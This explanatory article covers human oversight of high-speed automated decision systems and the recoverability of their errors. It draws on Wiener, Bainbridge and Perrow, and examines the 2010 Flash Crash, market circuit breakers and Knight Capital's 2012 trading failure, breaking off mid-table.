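# Human oversight of high-speed automated decision systems and the recoverability of errors

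## Machine speed, human deliberation and what it means to recover from an error

An automated decision system is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include trading programs, missile defences, software that calculates benefit debts, cloud control systems and AI agents. Human oversight is how people watch, correct and stop such a system. Many of these systems act faster than people can think, so a mistake may continue for some time before anyone steps in, and some of its effects may be impossible to undo.

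The concern that machines may act too fast for people to correct them is older than most of the technology. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a December 1959 lecture, published in the journal *Science* the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance, because criticism is useless if it arrives after the machine has finished. Similarly, a driver may see a wall too late to brake before hitting it.

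Wiener attributed the problem more to a lack of information than to a lack of physical control. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. An off switch is little help to someone who does not know it is time to use it. The machine need not be fast in absolute terms. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

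His advice concerned machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". He wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such machines is the one we want, which requires a lot of foresight. But he named two conditions, speed and irrevocability, and people who cannot slow a machine down may still be able to protect themselves by making its mistakes reversible.

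### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight usually place the person in one of three positions, which Scharre (2016) describes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then waits for a person to approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the system acts.

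Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on circumstances as much as on the device. A household thermostat runs with nobody in the loop while the family is out, but if it is connected to a phone, somebody is on the loop, at least while looking at the phone. Speed also matters. A self-driving car with a steering wheel nominally has a supervisor, but Scharre calls the wheel "merely the illusion of control" when the car is moving at highway speed in dense traffic and the person in the seat is inattentive. A person can therefore go from being on the loop to being out of it without anyone redesigning the system.

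Even a person supervising a system in real time may have very little to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to sort human roles by how much the person can change the result. Someone who can only halt the machine performs "trivial monitoring", like a driver whose navigation program offers a single route to take or ignore. The paper acknowledges that stopping a bad action can matter enormously, but warns that people in this role make convenient scapegoats for failures outside their control, which is a problem for laws that require a human reviewer.

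Military writers disagree about human oversight of autonomous weapons. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group, holds that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping in realistic conditions, because people tend to trust the machine's output and have too little time to question it. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that because operators are limited in what they can do after activation, policy should define the human judgment required throughout the process, including the decision to switch the weapon on. This is sensible where speed rules out live approval, but judgment exercised beforehand cannot catch a fault that nobody foresaw.

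### Time scales

Trading firms' automated systems race to act on the same price change, much faster than a person could deliberate. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified these races from stock exchange messages, which record failed attempts to trade as well as successful ones. A race occurred about once a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, and the most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

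Human reaction is more than 20,000 times slower. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, and the average response took 231 milliseconds. This is a lower bound, because the subjects knew what was coming and what to do, and had nothing to decide.

A considered judgment takes at least several minutes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) reported that operators of manually controlled industrial plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act sooner has to rely on minimal information.

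Institutions need months or years to respond to an error. When American investigators confirmed in 1991 that an air bag had killed someone, the road safety regulator began collecting cases and warning parents. It asked for public comment on technical remedies in November 1995 and announced a comprehensive plan in November 1996, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). Those five years are about thirteen orders of magnitude longer than a trading race. Many committees move faster, but there is a limit to how much they should be hurried. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University points out in *The Politics of Speed* (2026) that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are deliberately slow, so that they can weigh consequences and build legitimacy.

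### Machine decisions that nobody supervises

Societies have nonetheless accepted some machine decisions that no person could approve in time. An air bag inflates in less than a twentieth of a second, before the occupant could react. A protective relay on a power line measures the current and trips a breaker when the readings indicate a fault. A nuclear reactor's protection system drops control rods into the core when its measurements cross a limit.

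Each of these devices has a narrow task. The air bag's control unit has to determine whether a crash is severe enough to fire the bag, and designers generally set the threshold for frontal bags at the equivalent of hitting a fixed barrier at 8 to 14 miles per hour. The devices have also been tested at length. NHTSA, the US regulator, requires cars to meet safety criteria with dummies that represent infants, small children and small women. The relay and the reactor also have a known safe state to fall back on, which is a dead line for the relay and a halted chain reaction for the reactor. The air bag has no such state once it fires, but it fires only once, so it cannot repeat the error.

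NHTSA credits frontal air bags with saving more than 50,000 lives over 30 years, but also attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to the bags themselves, in crashes of minor to moderate severity. Most of the dead were passengers, and over 90 percent of those passengers were children and infants. Nearly nine in ten deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998. By 2008, after redesign and a long campaign to move children to the back seat, investigators confirmed a single case. Part of the "long testing" therefore took place on the road. People supervised the design over years, which worked because each error was confined to one car and left evidence that investigators could examine.

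Bainbridge argued that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

### Why supervision fails

For slower failures, the usual answer is to keep a person at the controls. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process industries and flight decks, explained why this often works less well than expected. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including taking over when things go wrong. But operators lose skills they don't use. A practised operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while one who has spent months watching may repeatedly overshoot, unable to tell whether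 the plant is malfunctioning or the corrections were clumsy. Operators also have to take over when the plant is in an unusual state, which requires more skill than normal.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Worst of all, if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person, anyone asked to check its decisions as they happen has what Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

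Her half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, and she noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice. A reliable system that rarely needs an operator may therefore require the most spending on training. Simulators help operators train for known emergencies but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article summarising his theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures interact in ways that no designer anticipated. Tight coupling means that the process allows no delays, its steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies or staff, so one failure triggers the next before anyone can step in.

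Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Scharre retells with the timings. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling system started, but somebody had left one of its valves closed, and a repair tag covered the indicator light. The reactor shut itself down as intended, but its core kept producing heat, and a pressure-release valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. In the meantime they followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted. By Perrow's account, all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours in. Intervention at human speed worked only because enough of the plant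 was still intact.

Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous systems of this kind. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They fault him for treating redundancy (extra backups and safety devices) as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove hazards and loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. They add that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

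The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Perrow also cites air traffic control as a system that people made safer by loosening it. They still dispute how often anyone will pay for the slack. Whichever side is right, recovery measures, like lifeboats, can work against faults that nobody predicted, which neither Wiener's carefully chosen purpose nor Bainbridge's simulator can guarantee.

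### Recovery and the arithmetic of loss

Recovering from an error means first stopping the harmful actions, then reversing their effects where possible. Returning a system or its records to an earlier state, for instance by restoring a database from a backup, is called rollback. Where reversal is impossible, a compensating action may offset the damage, as a refund offsets a wrongful charge. Some harm can be neither reversed nor offset, such as a death, the exposure of a secret, or the loss of a family's home while they waited for the refund. An error counts as recoverable if people can reverse its effects or make them good within a stated time and at a stated cost. The definition needs both limits because almost any financial loss is recoverable with unlimited time and money.

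Scharre provides the starting point for measuring this. His "damage potential" is the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it, and it depends on how hazardous the task is and how long correction takes. Adding the possibility of repair gives:

*lasting loss = harm per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to halt) × (1 − recoverable share)*

The bracket in the middle is the stopping time, which runs from the first harmful action to the last. It has three parts, each with a different remedy. Alarms shorten detection, clear authority shortens the decision, and a kill switch, which stops a system at once, shortens the halt. The halt is easy to forget. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a weapon that can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for radars to attack. Its operators can stop launching more of them but cannot recall those already in the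 air.

A hypothetical payment program starts sending money to the wrong accounts at $2,000 a minute. Staff notice after 30 minutes, argue for 15 and need 5 more to shut it down. The stopping time is 50 minutes and the gross loss is $100,000. If the bank can recover 80 percent, the lasting loss is $20,000. An instant kill switch would save only the last 5 minutes, reducing the lasting loss to $18,000. An alarm that cut detection from 30 minutes to 5 would reduce it from $20,000 to $10,000. Raising the recoverable share from 80 to 90 percent would do the same without any faster reaction.

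If the program runs ten times as fast with the same staff, the firm can hold the lasting loss at $20,000 only by stopping the program within 5 minutes or being able to recover 98 percent of the money. As machines speed up and people do not, limiting the firm's loss depends increasingly on how much of the money it can recover.

The formula is a simplification that assumes a constant rate of harm and a fixed recoverable share. If the damage rate doubled every ten minutes, slightly more than half of the total over 50 minutes would fall in the last ten, and an average rate taken from the early minutes would badly understate the loss. The recoverable share also changes over time, since money still in the wrong account an hour later may be gone the next day.

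Harm can also spread beyond the system where it began. Copies of the same software share the same flaws, so Scharre advises militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of a type operating at once could cause. Separate programs can also trigger one another, as they did in the American stock market crash of May 2010. Counting only one firm's losses leaves out the harm its error caused to others.

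Finally, stopping may itself do harm. Halting the payment program also holds up the wages and rents it was paying correctly. Bainbridge noted that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised, because nobody can simply shut it down. Safety equipment can even cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues recount how, in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core.

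## The Flash Crash of 2010 and automatic trading halts

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main American share indexes fell more than 5 percent in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*. Two federal agencies investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Their staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. Separate automated systems had triggered one another, though most were doing roughly what their owners had told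 them to do.

### From 2:32 to 2:51 p.m.

The two staffs published their final report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's chronology at length, and a trade-press article, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, gives more of the report's figures.

Traders had been nervous all day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent and many buyers were holding back. This was clearest in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In the morning, orders to buy about $6 billion worth of E-Minis were waiting to be filled. By early afternoon the total had fallen to $2.65 billion.

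At 2:32 a mutual fund company, widely identified in news reports as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge to offset losses if the shares it owned fell. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had spread a sale of at least that size over five hours within the previous year and done part of it by hand.

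A program that sells in proportion to trading volume may sell faster even when there are no more buyers. Suppose its target is 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the minute's volume reaches 100,000, the target rises to 9,000, although no new buyers have entered the market.

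High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very large numbers of contracts but seldom hold many for long, were among the first to buy the E-Mini contracts that the mutual fund's program was selling. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., as the E-Mini's price fell about 3 percent. Other traders bought E-Minis and sold the equivalent shares to profit from small gaps between the two prices, which spread the fall to the stock market. As volume rose, the mutual fund's program sold faster.

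The fall was steepest just after 2:45. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 percent. The remaining orders to buy were worth $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. The selling program kept running until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, which left about 40,000 for the six minutes after it. The price rose even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as before, because buyers had returned.

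### Why five seconds could be enough

The exchange's owner, CME Group, calls the mechanism Stop Logic. It is meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If the exchange's computers calculate that the waiting stop orders would move the E-Mini outside a range of 6 index points, they suspend trading. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day, which sets a single starting price from the accumulated orders.

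The five-second trading halt was 500,000 times as long as the ten-microsecond races that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London, so trading programs had ample time to recalculate. A person could have pressed a button about twenty times during the halt, but would hardly have had time to find out what was wrong.

The auction probably mattered as much as the wait. When a price is falling several times a second, anyone who offers to buy is likely to overpay, because the offer is out of date almost at once. In an auction, buyers can revise their offers until the price is set. It also helped that American companies were still worth about what they had been worth ten minutes earlier, so some people wanted to buy once they could do so without an immediate loss. A five-second pause would have done little to stop a fall caused by a bank failure.

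The price began to recover within seconds of the pause, and the regulators' staffs took this as evidence that pausing a market can work. A single case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers. The same mechanism had already been triggered several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

The exchange had already decided when to halt trading by setting the limit, so no time was lost while people noticed the problem and argued about what to do. But the halt could not begin until the price reached the limit, and by then the E-Mini had been falling fast for about four and a half minutes.

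### Shares that went on falling

The pause applied to one contract on one exchange, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which shut down their programs when prices moved too far. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but when many did it at once, hardly any buyers were left.

Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, the people at those firms then had to take over from automated systems and decide whether to return to the market. According to FOW's account of the staff report, they wondered whether the prices were bad data, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether something catastrophic had happened they had not yet heard about. Some switched to trading by hand but could manage only a few securities at a time.

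As a result, some shares traded at absurd prices. Market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, had left placeholder offers known as stub quotes at prices such as one cent or $100,000, never expecting anyone to trade at them. Once the real offers had gone, automatic orders to sell at any price went to the placeholders. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed.

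CME Group blamed the crash partly on the stock exchanges' lack of coordination. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, and that afternoon it slowed trading in Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M. Orders then went to other exchanges, which might have fewer buyers. CME had an interest in this explanation because its own futures product was under suspicion. The regulators' preliminary report included both this criticism and the opposite view, that the slowdown had given buyers time to arrive. Either way, a halt is less effective when traders can avoid it by using another exchange.

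### The dispute over causes

The final staff report identified the mutual fund's sale, in a market already short of buyers, as the main trigger. CME Group (2010) objected that the sale was a genuine hedge. It also said the sale made up only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day and less than 9 percent of the volume while the selling program ran. The finance writer Varma, in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, wrote that the report had impressive graphs but few convincing answers.

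The size of the sale alone explains little. The preliminary report noted that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and the program did no harm in its last six minutes. The staffs attribute the crash to the combination of a large order, a thin market and a program that ignored price. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the program triggered the crash without being sufficient to cause it.

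Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with confidential exchange records covering every account that traded the June E-Mini contract from May 3 to May 6. They identified accounts that traded a lot without building up large positions, and divided them into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. They then compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. This relationship changed for the market makers during the crash, but for high-frequency traders it was the same as on the three days before.

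So the fast firms behaved as they had before, but they could never have absorbed the sale. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the fund was selling 75,000. Anyone who inferred from heavy trading on an ordinary afternoon that the market could absorb a sale of that size would have been badly wrong.

This finding does not fully clear high-frequency traders of blame. They also tended to buy just before prices rose, partly by taking other traders' offers before those traders could update them, and behaviour that is harmless on a quiet day may be harmful in a falling market. The paper is also not fully independent of the staff report, which drew on an early version of it. All four of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

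Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, of trying to move the E-Mini price in his favor with an automated program that placed orders he did not intend to fill. This is called spoofing. Aitan Goelman, the agency's enforcement director, said that Sarao was "a significant factor in market imbalance" and that the imbalance was one of the chief conditions for the crash, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.K. trader linked to 2010 flash crash*.

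Sarao's lawyers at Dechert (2020) report that he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He had faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. After four months in a London jail and what prosecutors called extraordinary cooperation, he received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

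Sarao's guilty plea established that he spoofed the market, but not that he caused the crash. The CFTC's complaint lists 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014 on which he allegedly distorted E-Mini prices, and only one was the day of the Flash Crash. His false sell orders may well have made matters worse when traders were already frightened. But even without him, the market would have been thin, the selling program would have been running, and firms would have been ready to withdraw all at once. Perrow's theory of accidents in tightly coupled systems fits the day better than any account that blames one person.

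### Twenty thousand cancelled trades

By the close of trading the indexes had largely recovered, but sales made near the bottom still stood. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60 percent above or below the security's price at 2:40 p.m. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities qualified. About 70 percent of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares.

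The 60 percent cutoff for canceling trades was arbitrary. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 (a fall of 62.5 percent) got it back, but someone who sold the same share for $17 (57.5 percent) did not. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares changed hands, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices. That leaves up to 40 million shares that traded further from their 2:40 prices, many of them not far enough for the trades to be canceled.

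Many ordinary investors lost money because they used stop-loss orders, which were meant to limit their losses but sold their shares at the worst moment of the day. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, said in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that an estimated $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. If each of those sales took place at 10 percent below the closing price, which she called a conservative assumption, the investors lost more than $200 million and the buyers gained a corresponding amount.

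Cancelling trades can also hurt the firms that made them. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 of those $40 shares at $15 during the crash and resold them a minute later at $35, for a profit of $20,000. The exchanges then cancel the purchase but let the resale stand. The firm now owes 1,000 shares that it does not have, and if it buys them back at $40, it loses $5,000 overall. Firms told the regulators' staffs that this risk was one factor in deciding whether to keep trading. Uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled therefore helped to drive away buyers who could have limited the damage. In September 2010 the exchanges adopted clearer rules on which trades they would cancel.

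Trades could be cancelled because a share trade is at first only an agreement. In 2010 the shares and money changed hands three business days later, so almost none had moved by the evening of May 6. The exchanges had a record of each trade, and brokers had accepted rules that allowed cancellation. Accenture shares are also interchangeable, so a seller lost nothing by getting back a different one. These conditions are absent when an interceptor missile hits the wrong aircraft, so that error cannot be undone in the same way.

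Even in this case, the repair corrected only the trading records. Investors withdrew money from American equity mutual funds every week between the crash and Schapiro's speech four months later, though she acknowledged that there might be several reasons for the withdrawals. A full account of that one afternoon took nearly five months to publish, which strengthened the SEC's case for a consolidated audit trail.

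### How American halts work today

The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not trip on May 6 because they required the Dow to fall at least 10 percent, and it was down about 9 percent at its lowest. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that required every exchange to stop trading an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

That dealt with the problem of orders moving to another exchange, but Schapiro pointed out that a single freak trade could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally. She suggested price bands instead, which would block the freak trade and let the rest continue. Bands also have a drawback, since a company may receive news that justifies a large change in price, and a full pause gives people time to work out what the new price should be.

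The system that American exchanges began introducing in 2013, known as Limit Up–Limit Down, uses both. It works like this for the shares of a large company priced above $3:

1. A central data processor calculates a reference price from the average of trades over the previous five minutes, and updates it when the average has moved by at least 1 percent.
2. It sets a band of 5 percent above and below the reference price. The band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day, and is wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares.
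3. Exchanges do not allow trades outside the band.
4. If the best price on offer gets stuck at the edge of the band, a 15-second countdown begins.
5. If buyers take the stranded orders, or the sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds, trading carries on. Otherwise the share's home exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes for all exchanges, and then reopens trading with an auction.

A share with a reference price of $40 has a band from $38 to $42. A large automatic sell order can push the price down to $38 but no further, so a one-cent trade is impossible. If shares offered at $38 remain unsold after 15 seconds, the pause begins. If buyers appear, trading continues and the band moves. Once the average price has fallen to $38.60, the lower limit becomes $36.67. A share can still fall a long way in a morning, but only in steps that give buyers a chance to appear.

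Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market until the next day. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, the thresholds on Tuesday are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The S&P 500 was more than 7 percent down at its low on May 6, 2010, so the present rule would have stopped trading that afternoon.

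A fifteen-minute trading halt is long enough for people to telephone a client, check the news or find out whether a computer has failed.

### Whether halts calm a market or hurry it

The price bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, and most of the halts were in funds. A fund's value depends on its holdings, and that morning many holdings had not opened or were moving too fast to price. This uncertainty, together with halts in some of the funds themselves, kept traders from safely correcting fund prices as they normally would. Several funds reopened only to halt again. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but they applied to each security separately and could not account for the links between securities. The exchanges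 later changed how they set reference prices and reopened halted securities.

China's market-wide halt rule was in force for four trading days. Starting on January 4, 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on January 7, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night. The two limits were so close together that after the first halt every investor could see that the market might close for the day within minutes, which made it sensible to sell immediately.

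As the price nears the level that triggers a trading halt, the prospect of the halt encourages selling. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models it in a market with optimistic investors, who have borrowed to buy shares, and pessimistic ones. Optimists cannot cut their positions during a halt if bad news arrives, so they reduce their borrowing before it begins. That leaves the pessimists with more influence over the price, which falls further and becomes more volatile. In the model, a circuit breaker therefore makes the market more likely to reach the level that triggers a halt.

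The result comes from a theoretical model of a market, and its strength depends on assumptions about how much investors disagree and borrow. It also concerns halts long enough to trap investors in their positions, so it is a poor argument against Stop Logic's five-second pause. China's 7 percent rule, which stopped trading until the next morning, is closer to the halts in the model.

The American experience in March 2020 was better. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, triggering a 15-minute trading halt each time. It never fell far enough to trigger the next halt, at 13 percent. On March 18 the index closed above the level that had triggered the halt, but on March 16 it closed 12 percent down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm,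 and the SEC made the rule permanent in 2022. This evidence is limited because the group was judging its own industry's rule, and there were only four halts in ten days, with governments and central banks intervening throughout. But the halts do show that a 7 percent limit does not necessarily cause the market to fall to the next limit, at least when the next limit is six percentage points lower.

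Single-stock pauses happen often enough to allow better statistical analysis. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared halted shares on the Nasdaq exchange with similar shares that narrowly avoided a halt. The pauses helped traders find a new price, but the halted shares were more volatile and more expensive to trade afterwards. This evidence suggests that halts are useful for stopping mistakes and bringing buyers together, despite these drawbacks.

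Longer trading hours make the single-stock bands harder to design. The bands were written for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but in November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays. Few people buy shares at three in the morning, so a modest sale could have the same effect as the $4.1 billion sale in 2010, and there may be too few trades in five minutes to give a meaningful average price. Automatic protection can run overnight, as it does in futures markets. The E-Mini already traded almost around the clock in 2010. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* describes another CME pause, called Velocity Logic, that suspends trading in related options along with the future.

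Price bands depend only on the price, so they apply equally to a person, a simple selling program and an AI agent. This makes them robust to new kinds of trader, but it also means they cannot oblige anyone to buy. If many firms came to rely on agents built on the same model, and those agents all withdrew at the same signal, the bands would prevent one-cent trades but would not bring back the buyers.

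## Knight Capital in 2012: a firm that could not stop its own orders

Automatic trading halts respond to prices, so they do little to stop a firm's software from placing orders the firm doesn't want. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in American listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

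### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that Knight had traded all the shares the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

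Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched the old function on. The error then developed as follows:

1. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
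2. On August 1, customer orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code and handled them correctly.
3. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg.
4. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

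If a customer had ordered 1,000 shares, ten child orders of 100 would have filled the order, but Power Peg would have sent thousands more at Knight's expense.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back.

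### Warnings that nobody read as warnings

The missed server had produced evidence of the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for the early session caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees received 97 of these emails before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If someone had investigated the first email, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before losing any money.

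Senior staff noticed a problem almost immediately after the market opened, when their monitoring screen showed a large position building up in the "33 Account". Knight used this account to temporarily hold trades that its systems could not match to a customer order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The screen did not display the account's limit or sound an alarm when a position exceeded it. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

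The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. At their average rate of growth, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed it in less than a second. No automatic control stopped the orders when the positions exceeded the limit.

### The rollback that spread the fault

Knight therefore spent most of the stopping time working out the cause and ending the orders. It had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders.

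In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step. But those servers still contained Power Peg, and customer orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the rollback allowed the fault on the eighth server to occur on all eight.

The old software had been harmless the day before because no orders carried the flag. When Knight restored it, orders with the flag were still arriving. A rollback made without a diagnosis can spread an error in this way, because the earlier version may not work with the inputs the system is now receiving.

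Staff could have disconnected the router from the market without first diagnosing the fault. This would have delayed many genuine customer orders, since SMARS alone accounted for at least 1 percent of American share trading. But the delay would probably have cost far less than leaving the router connected, and staff could then have compared the eight servers without losing money every minute.

Restoring the software could not reverse the trades either. Exchanges may cancel trades at absurd prices, as they did after the Flash Crash, but a trade at a plausible price normally stands even if one side made it by mistake. Knight instead took a compensating action, selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. It lost $460 million, about 7 percent of the combined $6.65 billion in positions, so it recovered most of the money.

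The remaining 7 percent was enough to push Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival that had helped rescue the firm, merged with it the following year, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

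In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million, after five minutes about $409 million, and after 15 minutes about $307 million.

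The loss cannot have grown at a constant rate, because the rollback caused more orders to trigger Power Peg. The SEC did not report when the rollback happened, so the last column of the table uses an invented case in which it came after 20 minutes and made the loss grow eight times as fast.

| Router stopped after | Loss at a constant rate | Loss if the rate rose eightfold after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
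| 1 minute | $10 million | $2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $10 million |
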